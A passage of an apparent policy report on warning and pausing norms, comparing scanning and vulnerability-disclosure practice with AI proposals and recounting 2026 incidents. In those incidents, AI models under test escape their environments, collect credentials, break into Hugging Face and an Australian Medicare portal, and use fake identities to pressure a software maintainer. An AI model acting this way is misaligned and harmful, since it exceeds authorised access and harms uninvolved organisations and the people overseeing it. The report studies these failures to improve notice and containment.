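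In April 2021 another student in the same group sent Linux patches that maintainers found useless or wrong. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suspected a new experiment and banned contributions from the entire university. The group said that these patches came from an unrelated bug-finding tool. On 24 April it apologised for the 2020 study and admitted that it should have consulted the Linux community and obtained permission. It explained that it had not asked because the maintainers would then have been looking out for the bad patches. It also withdrew its paper from a leading security conference. Volunteers re-examined more than 400 earlier contributions from the university and found that the great majority were sound.

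The ban worked because the maintainers had a say over what goes into Linux, which mattered to the researchers. The Australian company could likewise refuse the researchers' traffic. Both penalties were crude, and the Minnesota ban also affected people at the university who had nothing to do with the study.

### Asking who could be harmed

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), published nine years before the ban, had explained how an ethics review could miss people like the Linux maintainers. Funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, it adapts the principles of medical research ethics to computing. American rules protect "human subjects", defined by the data that a researcher collects about them. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues argue that reviewers should instead ask whether the research could harm anyone, including people who are not its subjects. By that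 test, the Minnesota review should have considered the maintainers and users of Linux.

*The Menlo Report* applies four principles. Respect for persons normally means informed consent. Beneficence means weighing likely harms against benefits. Justice means sharing the burdens fairly, and respect for law and the public interest includes being open about methods and accountable for results. *The Menlo Report* also tells researchers to prepare a list of people to notify if the work causes harm. Such a list would have helped in both routing experiments.

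The principles don't rule out deception. Under the American rules the report describes, a review board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare, and the research would be impracticable without it. Where appropriate, researchers must explain the study to the subjects afterwards. The report also suggests that network owners can sometimes consent on behalf of their customers. The Minnesota researchers could have tried something similar by asking a few senior Linux developers for permission without telling the individual reviewers. This would not have been full consent, because Linux maintainers don't work for the senior developers. But the senior developers could have set limits, made sure that no bad patch got through, and vouched for the study afterwards.

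### Working rules from internet scanning

Researchers who scan the internet can't ask everyone's permission. A scan sends a small message to many addresses to see which computers respond and what software they run. In 2013 a team at the University of Michigan released ZMap, a program that could scan almost the whole public internet from one computer in under 45 minutes. Earlier surveys had taken as long as three months.

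The Michigan team put a web page at its scanning addresses to explain the research, gave an email address and removed any network whose owner asked. It spread its messages out so that no network received many at once, and advised others to scan no more than their research needed. The team ran about 200 scans in a year and heard from 145 recipients, 15 of whom made threats. It excluded 91 organisations and individuals, who together held 0.11% of public addresses. The low number of requests is weak evidence that people didn't mind, because many recipients probably never noticed. Durumeric, Bailey and Halderman found in *An Internet-Wide View of Internet-Wide Scanning* (2014) that very few organisations blocked scans, and those that did had often noticed them by chance.

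An opt-out lets each owner refuse the use of its own systems without stopping the whole experiment. This avoids the problem that worried the Lake Lanoux tribunal, because no single owner can block the research. However, an owner must receive at least one scan before it can object.

The routing experiments, the scanning guidance and the Minnesota dispute support five working rules.

| Rule | What it gives the affected party | Where it falls short |
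|---|---|---|
| Identify yourself | A way to tell a test from an attack | Can spoil a study of how people react when unprepared |
| Publish a contact | Someone who can stop the test | A short test may end before anyone traces the problem |
| Offer an opt-out | Control over its own systems | Hard to offer in routing, where damage can arrive through a neighbour |
| Start small | Less damage from the first failure | Even one announcement can travel worldwide |
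| Stop on complaint | Protection from a repeat | Harm that nobody notices brings no complaint |

The Georgia Institute of Technology's scanners follow the first three. The university's *Opt-Out Page* identifies the machine as a research scanner, lists the addresses its scans come from and promises to respond immediately to requests for exclusion. *Attribution of Internet Probes*, by Vyncke, Donnet and Iurman, describes simple ways for researchers to make each test message traceable to a contact and a description of its purpose.

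Many scanners ignore these norms. Kasama, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Please Stop Knocking on My Door*, identified 46 scanning organisations and found that nearly 70% of the scanners apparently conducting surveys did not reveal who they were. About half of those that could be identified had no effective opt-out. Only seven checked that opt-out requests came from a legitimate administrator, so an outsider could have asked most of the others to exclude somebody else's network. A scanner that stays anonymous avoids complaints and loses little, which is the one-sided incentive the cost model predicts.

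### Disclosure deadlines

People who find security flaws have a related problem. The vendor (the company or project that makes the software) needs to know about a flaw to fix it, and users need to know to protect themselves. But attackers can also read a public warning, and *The Menlo Report* notes that they may act on it faster than defenders can.

Someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the vendor privately and keeps quiet until a fixed date. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, has given vendors 90 days since 2014, and only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house in Pittsburgh for such reports, normally allows 45 days. The deadline prevents the vendor from delaying publication indefinitely. Without one, a vendor may have little reason to hurry, because its users bear most of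 the losses.

Google reported in 2019 that vendors had fixed about 96% of Project Zero's findings by the deadline. Some would have done so anyway, but the figure suggests that 90 days is usually enough. It was not enough in January 2015, when Google published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Publishing early gave attackers two extra days and had almost no benefit for users. The next month Google introduced a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a fix on the way.

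The routing researchers faced the same conflict with less time to resolve it. Operators whose sessions were closing needed an explanation at once, but attackers could use the same explanation to close sessions themselves. In 2010 RIPE NCC sent a detailed notice that it regarded as private, and someone posted it to the public NANOG list the same day. In 2019 the researchers named FRR and the attribute on that list before FRR's developers had released ready-to-install packages with the fix.

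Since April 2021, if a vendor fixes a flaw within the 90 days, Project Zero has normally waited another 30 days before publishing the technical details, to give users time to install the fix.

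## Proposals for notice and pausing among AI developers, 2021 to mid-2026

The internet's rules for scanning and disclosure grew largely out of accidents and complaints. Researchers made most of the proposals for AI before the break-ins of summer 2026, drawing mainly on Cold War precedents.

The earliest proposals concerned armed forces. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested Cold War-style information-sharing as one way to manage the risks of military AI. Two days after President Biden took office, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) addressed the idea to the new administration in *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI*. They argued that the United States could work with other countries to make unintended conflict less likely while still pursuing military leadership.

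*AI and International Stability* (2021), written by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems such as drones, much like the one the American and Soviet navies had made for ships in 1972. The paper explains that soldiers can follow a broad instruction, such as defending a disputed border without starting a war, but an autonomous drone follows its programming even when the rules no longer make sense. The other side may not know whether anyone intended what the drone did.

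In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, at the University of California, held a workshop that applied the idea to the general-purpose models that companies sell. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list the measures the participants chose:

- crisis hotlines
- incident sharing
- published descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails
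- marks that identify AI-generated content
- joint exercises in attacking models to find their weaknesses
- rehearsals of a crisis around a table
- shared datasets and tests

Parties could adopt these measures without a treaty. Shoker and colleagues see this as a strength, because a reluctant government may still adopt them and a small measure can later become a formal rule.

The workshop did not cover cyber risks, which participants thought deserved a separate forum. Staff from OpenAI and from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models hacked into three years later, attended the workshop.

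### Hotlines and incident sharing

A hotline lets one government ask another whether a person or a machine was responsible for a dangerous act, and whether it was deliberate. Shoker and colleagues illustrate the problem with Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American cruiser Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system at first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged it to be civilian, but he trusted Aegis over his own judgment and did not speak up. The example supports questioning machines more than it supports hotlines, because the encounter lasted only minutes, which was too short for a call to Tehran.

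A hotline also fails if nobody answers. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, the Chinese armed forces refused a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Some researchers thought that Chinese officers saw such channels as a way to make American military activity look normal. Another researcher thought that no officer wanted to be blamed for a mistake or to pass bad news upwards. Shoker and colleagues conclude that a hotline may work only if both sides already agree on what is dangerous. Trump and Xi have since agreed, in September 2026, to set up a channel for AI incidents.

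The workshop's proposal for incident sharing was a database of international security incidents caused by AI models, focused on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. Public databases at the time relied mainly on journalism. The participants could not settle what counts as an incident. They distinguished dangerous new abilities, such as designing a biochemical agent, from large-scale misuse, such as a spam campaign. A *containment failure*, in which an AI test reaches systems outside the environment meant to hold it, doesn't clearly fit either category.

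They also left open why a company would take part and how anyone could check its reports without exposing trade secrets or users' data. Other industries remove names from reports, use trusted third parties or sign confidentiality agreements. The simplest version would be an informal meeting between AI companies. A more ambitious one would copy the emergency response teams that handle reports of computer attacks. Such teams routinely warn organisations at risk, so this version would do more for affected parties, most of whom would have no place in a meeting of AI companies.

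### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) tied notice to restraint. Frontier developers were already testing their models for dangerous abilities, but had no shared plan for what to do if they found any. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities.

Suppose a test finds that developer A's new model can break into well-defended networks. If this ability crosses the agreed danger threshold, the model has failed, and A stops training it, delays similar models, and releases none of them. A also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research. A company cannot restrict a model that outsiders have already downloaded, so Alaga and Schuett want participants not to publish frontier models for download.

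Developers B and C then need to hear about the result, either from A directly, through a public announcement, or through a third party such as an auditor. B and C then pause their own similar models and hold back related research.

During the pause, A isolates the model, guards it against theft and investigates why it failed. It may retrain the model or limit who can use it. B and C strengthen their own safeguards where needed. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting this threshold higher than the danger threshold and using harder and more varied tests.

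In this procedure, A isolates the model only after the test has found something, which is too late if the model escapes during the test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Alaga and Schuett saw part of this danger. They compare some tests to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it, and warn that an irresponsible tester could increase the risk.

They describe four versions of the scheme.

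| Version | How other developers hear | Who checks compliance | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Published results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | From the developer | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | From a shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
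| Required pausing | From a regulator | The regulator, with fines | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett think voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start but also the weakest. They want the law to require pausing eventually, but think a shared auditor offers the best balance until then. By mid-2026, frontier developers were testing their models for dangerous abilities and publishing many of the results, but they had not publicly committed to pausing when a competitor's model failed such a test.

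In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, an idea that overlaps with part of the auditor version. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that he was thinking of organisations such as METR. In 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, was the only organisation that Alaga and Schuett thought could do the auditor's job.

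### Defection, false alarms and failed tests

A developer that keeps working while the others pause can gain a lead, and the temptation is greatest when the model is most valuable. A contract may not prevent this, because courts often order a party that breaks one to pay damages rather than do what it promised. Alaga and Schuett suggest penalties tied to revenue, and pressure on cloud companies to cut off computing power during a pause. A single developer that carries on may be enough to cause the harm, and the chance that all of them pause falls as their number grows. If each is 90% likely to keep its word, independently of the rest, two will both pause 81% of the time, but five will all pause only 59% of the time.

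A developer could also falsely report a dangerous result, either to hold up its competitors if it is leading or to catch up if it has fallen behind. In the cost model, a false notice leads its recipient to take some unnecessary precautions, whereas here it would stop the recipient's main business. Alaga and Schuett propose making the testing transparent and protecting whistleblowers, since faking a result would probably require several teams to cooperate.

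They also considered the objection that an American pause would let China catch up. In 2023 they thought this worry was overblown, partly because Chinese companies had less reason to build frontier models and struggled to get the best chips. This argument is weaker now that the best Chinese models are only months behind.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as failure, and Alaga and Schuett leave the danger threshold open. A low threshold would cause constant pauses, but a high one could miss a dangerous model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that small changes in how a tester words a question can greatly change the score, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. They also cite Righetti's point that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably no help in making a bioweapon, but one that can answer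 them is not necessarily dangerous.

Righetti wants tests that would persuade policymakers beyond doubt, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to produce evidence that a model is safe. Their rule would be more protective, because when safety was uncertain the developer would have to wait instead of exposing outsiders to the risk. But it would be hard to satisfy with present methods. Britain's AI safety institute has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe.

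### The objection from competition law

Competition law treats a joint pause, which is an agreement among competitors to produce less, much more harshly than sharing the information that a model has failed a test. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the American Sherman Act prohibits those that unreasonably restrain trade.

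Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could reduce the antitrust risk by committing separately to pause, reporting dangerous results without mentioning their plans, and communicating through an auditor or regulator. These precautions would also remove much of the reassurance that coordination is meant to provide, because a developer would pause without knowing whether its competitors would. Using an auditor may not remove the antitrust risk, since American courts can treat competitors that coordinate through a common intermediary as parties to a single agreement.

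Good intentions may be no defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers justify its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would be unsafe. An expert consulted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason not to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition.

Other lawyers are more hopeful. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He would defend it as an ancillary restraint, a limit on competition that serves a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the companies should have emphasised shared safety procedures and treated slower releases as a side effect, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA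 veulent ralentir*. The same article cites the European Commission's fine of about a billion dollars on carmakers that agreed not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. That precedent counts more against agreements to limit safety measures than against agreements to pause.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers accept that each company may slow its own work, but say that an agreement to slow down together reduces the value of what they pay for.

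The subscribers' complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said the company would not wait for one. The subscribers will still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, because competitors can publicly support the same policy without one.

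Companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson suspects they want to keep out new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Justice Department antitrust head Stanley Woodward was more open and offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption but would welcome official guidance.

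*The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral) reports that the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. That month the Justice Department again invited companies to ask in advance whether it would challenge a plan, a request it answers with a business review letter. Four weeks later it withdrew one such letter that it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). These letters cannot stop private customers from suing. In Holland & Knight's view, an existing law on joint research gives only partial protection.

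The best precedent for notice is a 2014 statement in which the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An article on Mondaq treats sharing incident reports and model vulnerabilities as similar, and discussing release dates or the pace of development as legally riskier. Frontier developers can therefore probably warn each other about a dangerous result, but they would need government help to agree on a joint pause without antitrust risk. Warning a possible victim should raise even less concern, because a hospital or a small software company usually doesn't compete with the developer.

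### Reports, training notices and a conditional treaty

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) addresses notice but not pausing. It proposes that developers give governments details of their current and planned training runs. Developers should also share test results, reports of incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities, and descriptions of safeguards with governments, other developers and independent experts. Following the logic of a repeated game, developers would receive this shared information only if they contributed their own.

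Kolt and colleagues' examples of reportable events include a model that gains access to an unauthorised network, so OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would have qualified. But they do not list victims among the recipients of reports. Hugging Face could have received the report if it had taken part as a developer, an option that an ordinary company would not have had.

To overcome companies' reluctance to report, Kolt and colleagues suggest removing names from the versions that other developers and experts see, but not from those that governments receive. This could encourage honest reports, but a victim who saw only the anonymous version would not learn whom to ask for help. They also suggest legal protection for companies that report. In the cost model, this protection is useful if it stops a report from adding to the company's liability, but harmful if it also excuses the company from paying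 for the damage. California and the European Union have since required frontier developers to report serious incidents to public authorities.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, comes closest to the Cold War launch notice. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models, including before and during training where appropriate. Belfield proposes that a company disclose, before a large training run:

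- when it will start and finish
- how much computing power it will use
- what kinds of data it will include
- what the model should be able to do, and which risk thresholds it may approach
- where the computers are, who owns them and what powers them
- how the company will monitor the run and protect it
- who will test the model, and with how much time and support

A recipient could partly check such a notice by seeing whether the stated training time, computing power, data and expected ability roughly match, much as American officers could check a Soviet launch against a faxed notice. A mismatch would justify further questions. Belfield proposes publishing some of the information and giving riskier details only to the company's home government. This should also avoid the competition law problems that could arise if companies shared the information privately with chosen competitors.

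Governments and testers could use the notice to prepare, but it covers the creation of a model, not the dangerous tests a company may run on it months later. A hospital that learned of a training run in March would still not know about a hacking test in July. Some of this notice is now compulsory in Europe, where a developer must tell the European Commission when a model will pass a computing threshold. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring American developers to report their training.

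Scholefield and colleagues also propose a threshold based on computing power, but theirs would trigger oversight under a treaty. Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, and governments can count and withhold the chips that supply it. The proposals they reviewed set the starting threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range, and Scholefield and colleagues expect treaty members to revise it as training methods improve. Above the threshold, auditors would examine the model, the company's security and its management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

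No such treaty exists, but it would in effect require consent from public bodies instead of from neighbours or competitors. That would partly address the Lake Lanoux tribunal's worry about an arbitrary veto, though institutes from rival countries might still divide along national lines.

### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that fear would restrain the development of superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. They expect a government to disable a rival's project before it succeeds, because the government would feel threatened whether the rival lost control of the superintelligence or kept control and became overwhelmingly powerful. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

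*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the threat of sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centres and chip supply chains. The threat alone might make governments hold back, but only if each side could see the other's projects and was able to sabotage them. The paper's precedents include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. These are weak support for a standoff between equals, because the Allies were already at war with Germany, and Iran and North Korea were much weaker than the United States.

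*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race because deterrence would slow both sides, but warns that it could lead to military escalation. The paper adds that companies may learn to protect their projects from hackers and covert saboteurs. Governments could then threaten only missile attacks, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable.

The threat of sabotage would also discourage developers from giving notice, because a rival planning an attack would want to know when a training run starts and where the computers are, two of the items on Belfield's list. The threat would do little to protect bystanders, since no government is likely to attack a data centre because a test there broke into a foreign company's servers. Sabotage can also endanger outsiders. Stuxnet, a computer worm built to damage Iranian centrifuges, spread to thousands of machines in other countries.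 No government has publicly adopted the policy.

### A missile test and an AI test compared

Cold War notices worked under conditions that AI tests only partly share.

| | Missile test | AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders observe it? | Yes, with satellites and radar | Rarely, unless it reaches their systems |
| Does the experimenter know the impact area? | Yes, because it chooses the target | No, because an escaped model could reach almost any connected computer |
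| How many parties run such tests? | A few states | Many companies, research groups and governments |
| Is the risk mutual? | Yes between nuclear powers, but not for bystanders | Partly between developers, but not for most others |
| Does the experimenter know that others are in danger? | Usually | Often not |

A company can run a hacking test without anyone outside noticing, whereas a government that broke the 1988 agreement by firing a missile without notice could expect the other side to see the launch. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) explain in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that software is hard to verify, and that the openness needed to show compliance can also expose weaknesses. Shoker and colleagues note that monitoring has therefore concentrated on hardware. But a satellite picture of a data centre cannot show whether its computers are testing a cyberweapon or answering customers.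 Concern for reputation also does little to enforce notice, because customers will usually learn of an unannounced test only if it causes harm.

A navy can close an area of sea to keep others out of danger. An AI test also has a boundary, but no outsiders are inside it, and the danger to them begins when a model crosses it. If a developer declared the whole internet a danger area, internet users would have no practical way to respond. The open-ended danger area around Bikini had a similar fault on a smaller scale.

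Each superpower could assume that an unexplained missile from its rival's territory belonged to that rival, but Hugging Face had to consider several possible attackers. Few companies can train a frontier model, but many more people can test one or download a slightly weaker one. Lamberth and Scharre think AI's wide availability makes controls difficult but not always impossible. Internet scanning, where many operators already ignore the norm of identifying themselves, may be a better comparison for notice than missile launches.

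Frontier developers have a selfish reason to exchange warnings because they share some of the risk, since a test at one company could lead to a break-in at another. Armed forces also share an interest in avoiding an unintended war, which is why CNAS thought such measures promising for military AI. But a hospital has no dangerous tests of its own to announce in return, and neither did the fishing crew near Bikini.

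The last difference is probably the most important. A missile crew knows that a launch may alarm others, while a developer that trusts its test environment doesn't think there is anyone to warn. The nuclear planners at Bikini and the engineers at Chernobyl also misjudged what their experiments could do. But since July 2026, a developer that tests a model's hacking ability can hardly claim that an escape is unforeseeable, although it still may not know where the model would go.

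The comparison works best for hotlines between governments, where the main danger is misunderstanding, and for notices of large training runs, which have a date and a place. It is weak for containment failures. This difference shows in whom the proposals would warn.

| Proposal | Main recipient | Would a likely victim hear? |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | A rival government | Only if that government passes it on |
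| Incident sharing | Other companies or an emergency response team | Possibly, from the response team |
| Coordinated pausing | Other developers, or a regulator | Only if someone publishes the result |
| Reporting of safety information | Governments, participating developers and experts | Only if it takes part |
| Notice before training | The public or the home government | In general terms, without a warning about a particular test |
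| Conditional treaty | AI safety institutes | Not directly |
| Threat of sabotage | A rival government | No |

None of these proposals requires a developer to warn the owners of the systems a test is most likely to reach. A developer can find out which outside services its test environment connects to, even though it cannot name every possible victim. It could give the owners of those services the dates of a risky test, a way to recognise its traffic, and the phone number of someone who can stop it.

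## AI tests that broke into other organisations' systems, May to October 2026

During 2026, AI models under test at several companies got out of the environments meant to hold them, or went beyond what their testers had authorised, and entered other organisations' systems. The companies mostly found out afterwards, sometimes months later, and differed in how long they then took to tell the people affected.

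### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI had its first warning about six weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, was reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the company's research network. Staff traced it to a test of hacking ability, and the on-call team said the test did not need to stop.

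By 5 July the agents had disabled a shared piece of software, and staff discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and repaired it. The next day they told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw involved, and on 7 July they restarted the tests. Agents were back on the internet within about a day.

OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these early signs should have led to a faster response. The leaders who dealt with the July failure had not understood the significance of what the other team saw in May. In a similar failure, Norway's 1995 launch notice probably reached the Russian government but not the radar crews.

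The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents were looking for answers to their test. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected keys to its cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. Two days before that, they had broken into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, while it was still working out what the attacker had taken. The company told users in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that it did not know which model the system used. It advised them to replace their access tokens (the digital keys to their accounts) and gave an address for questions. It had also reported the attack to the police.

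On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its own agents were responsible. Another alert came on 19 July, and about five and a half hours later staff began stopping the tests, though they still saw no connection with Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably the attackers and told Hugging Face the same day. OpenAI (2026) announced this publicly on 21 July. The company's blog post of 26 August can be read as dating both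 the private and public notices to 21 July, but the technical report describes the sequence in much more detail and is probably right that the private notice came on 20 July.

Agents had also been on Hugging Face's site in May, but this became known only after the July announcement. On 13 May an agent used another person's exposed access token to look for a file there. On 26 May other agents found six such tokens and used them to create a repository and set up a relay for internet traffic. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this activity to the July break-in. But the May activity weakens the argument that nobody could have guessed where an escaped model would go, because models had already gone to Hugging Face twice and the evidence was in OpenAI's logs.

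On 28 July, OpenAI added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. It promised to keep notifying the owners of those services directly. These notices may not reach the account holders, who need to know about the exposed credentials just as much.

### Anthropic and its testing partner

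The announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, each involving a different outside organisation, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to the organisation's live systems. They involved six runs, four of them against the same organisation, and the earliest dated from April, according to Willison (2026). Anthropic published the findings on 30 July.

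All three incidents involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that left the environment connected to the internet. When two companies run an experiment together, each can assume that the other has isolated it. If both do, neither sees a reason to warn outsiders, and after an accident it may be unclear which company should.

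Irregular began its own investigation, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic said many factors had contributed and that it was treating the incidents in the spirit of a "blameless postmortem". Engineers use this term for a review that studies a failure without looking for someone to punish, which encourages staff to admit mistakes. This is sensible inside a company, but the organisations whose systems the models entered have a separate interest in knowing who was responsible and who will pay for the repairs.

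Anthropic's first count of incidents was too low. To disclose quickly, it had used AI agents to search the transcripts, and the search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. The company found those tests in August while collecting transcripts for the outside evaluator METR. Anthropic reported in a later assessment that they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that this incident also took place in a test built by the same partner, and that Anthropic says it has notified all the affected parties. The Next Web had reported over the summer that breaches at three AI companies had one testing vendor in common. If many developers rely on the same firm, a fault there can endanger outsiders in several companies' tests at once, and a single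 warning from that firm could help all its clients.

### Google, Meta and a software maintainer

NDTV's *OpenAI Bots Access US Census Data, Company Alerts Dozens Of Organisations* reports that models from Google DeepMind and Meta also hacked outside systems. Google disclosed its three cases only after a newspaper asked about them. It may have warned the systems' owners privately before then, but other companies running similar tests could not learn from the cases until Google disclosed them. Anthropic, for example, began its review because OpenAI had gone public.

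A test can also harm people directly. In a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, a model used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. Linux developers had complained about a similar deception by University of Minnesota researchers, who had at least written the messages themselves and chosen who received them.

### The Australian Medicare portal

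In June an OpenAI model was asked to research public spending on medicines. After failing to get data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It bypassed the site's restrictions and read public and non-public files.

Most reports date the Australian breach to 18 June. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July, almost certainly by mistake. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) and OpenAI both give June. The widely quoted 84-day delay before OpenAI gave notice on 10 September also fits only the June date, since 18 July was 54 days earlier.

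The figure of 84 days is one day too high, because it counts from an American date to an Australian one. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. They place the access between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June and the notice 83 days later, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, both in eastern Australian time.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during the wider review that followed the Hugging Face break-in. That was at least 29 days before the company told anyone in Australia. In early September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

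The notice was a five-paragraph email to a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It described the flaw, said that OpenAI had found no sign of access to patient records, and offered a briefing. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and missed the email on the first day. They read it on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began checking the flaw the following Monday. On 15 September the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security for the government. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

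OpenAI had some reason to use the mailbox, because Services Australia had set it up to receive security tips from the public, and researchers normally report flaws to such addresses. But OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own model, and its email arrived among tips that included hoaxes. A telephone call to the agency's security staff would have been much harder to miss.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September and called the delay and the way notice was given unacceptable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, Albanese said Altman had acknowledged the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here". Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the public service, admitted her side could have managed the mailbox better. The government closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems and began investigating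 why its own security agencies had not noticed the breach.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that OpenAI apologised and named three more Australian bodies whose websites its models had accessed without authorisation in June. They were the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, Victoria's health department and New South Wales's crime statistics bureau.

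### How long the affected parties waited

The table covers the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. "Discovery" means discovery by the experimenter, and the Medicare dates are in Australian time.

| Affected party | Activity | Discovery | Notice to the affected party | Public disclosure | Activity to discovery | Discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days | Same day |
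| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the prime minister | At most 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Three other Australian agencies (OpenAI) | June | Mid-August | Between 10 and 24 September | 28 September | About 7 to 11 weeks | About 4 to 6 weeks |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Between 21 and 30 July | All notified | 30 July | About 12 to 17 weeks for the earliest | At most 9 days from discovery to publication |
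| One organisation (Anthropic) | January | August | Notified | Later assessment | About 6 to 8 months | Unclear |

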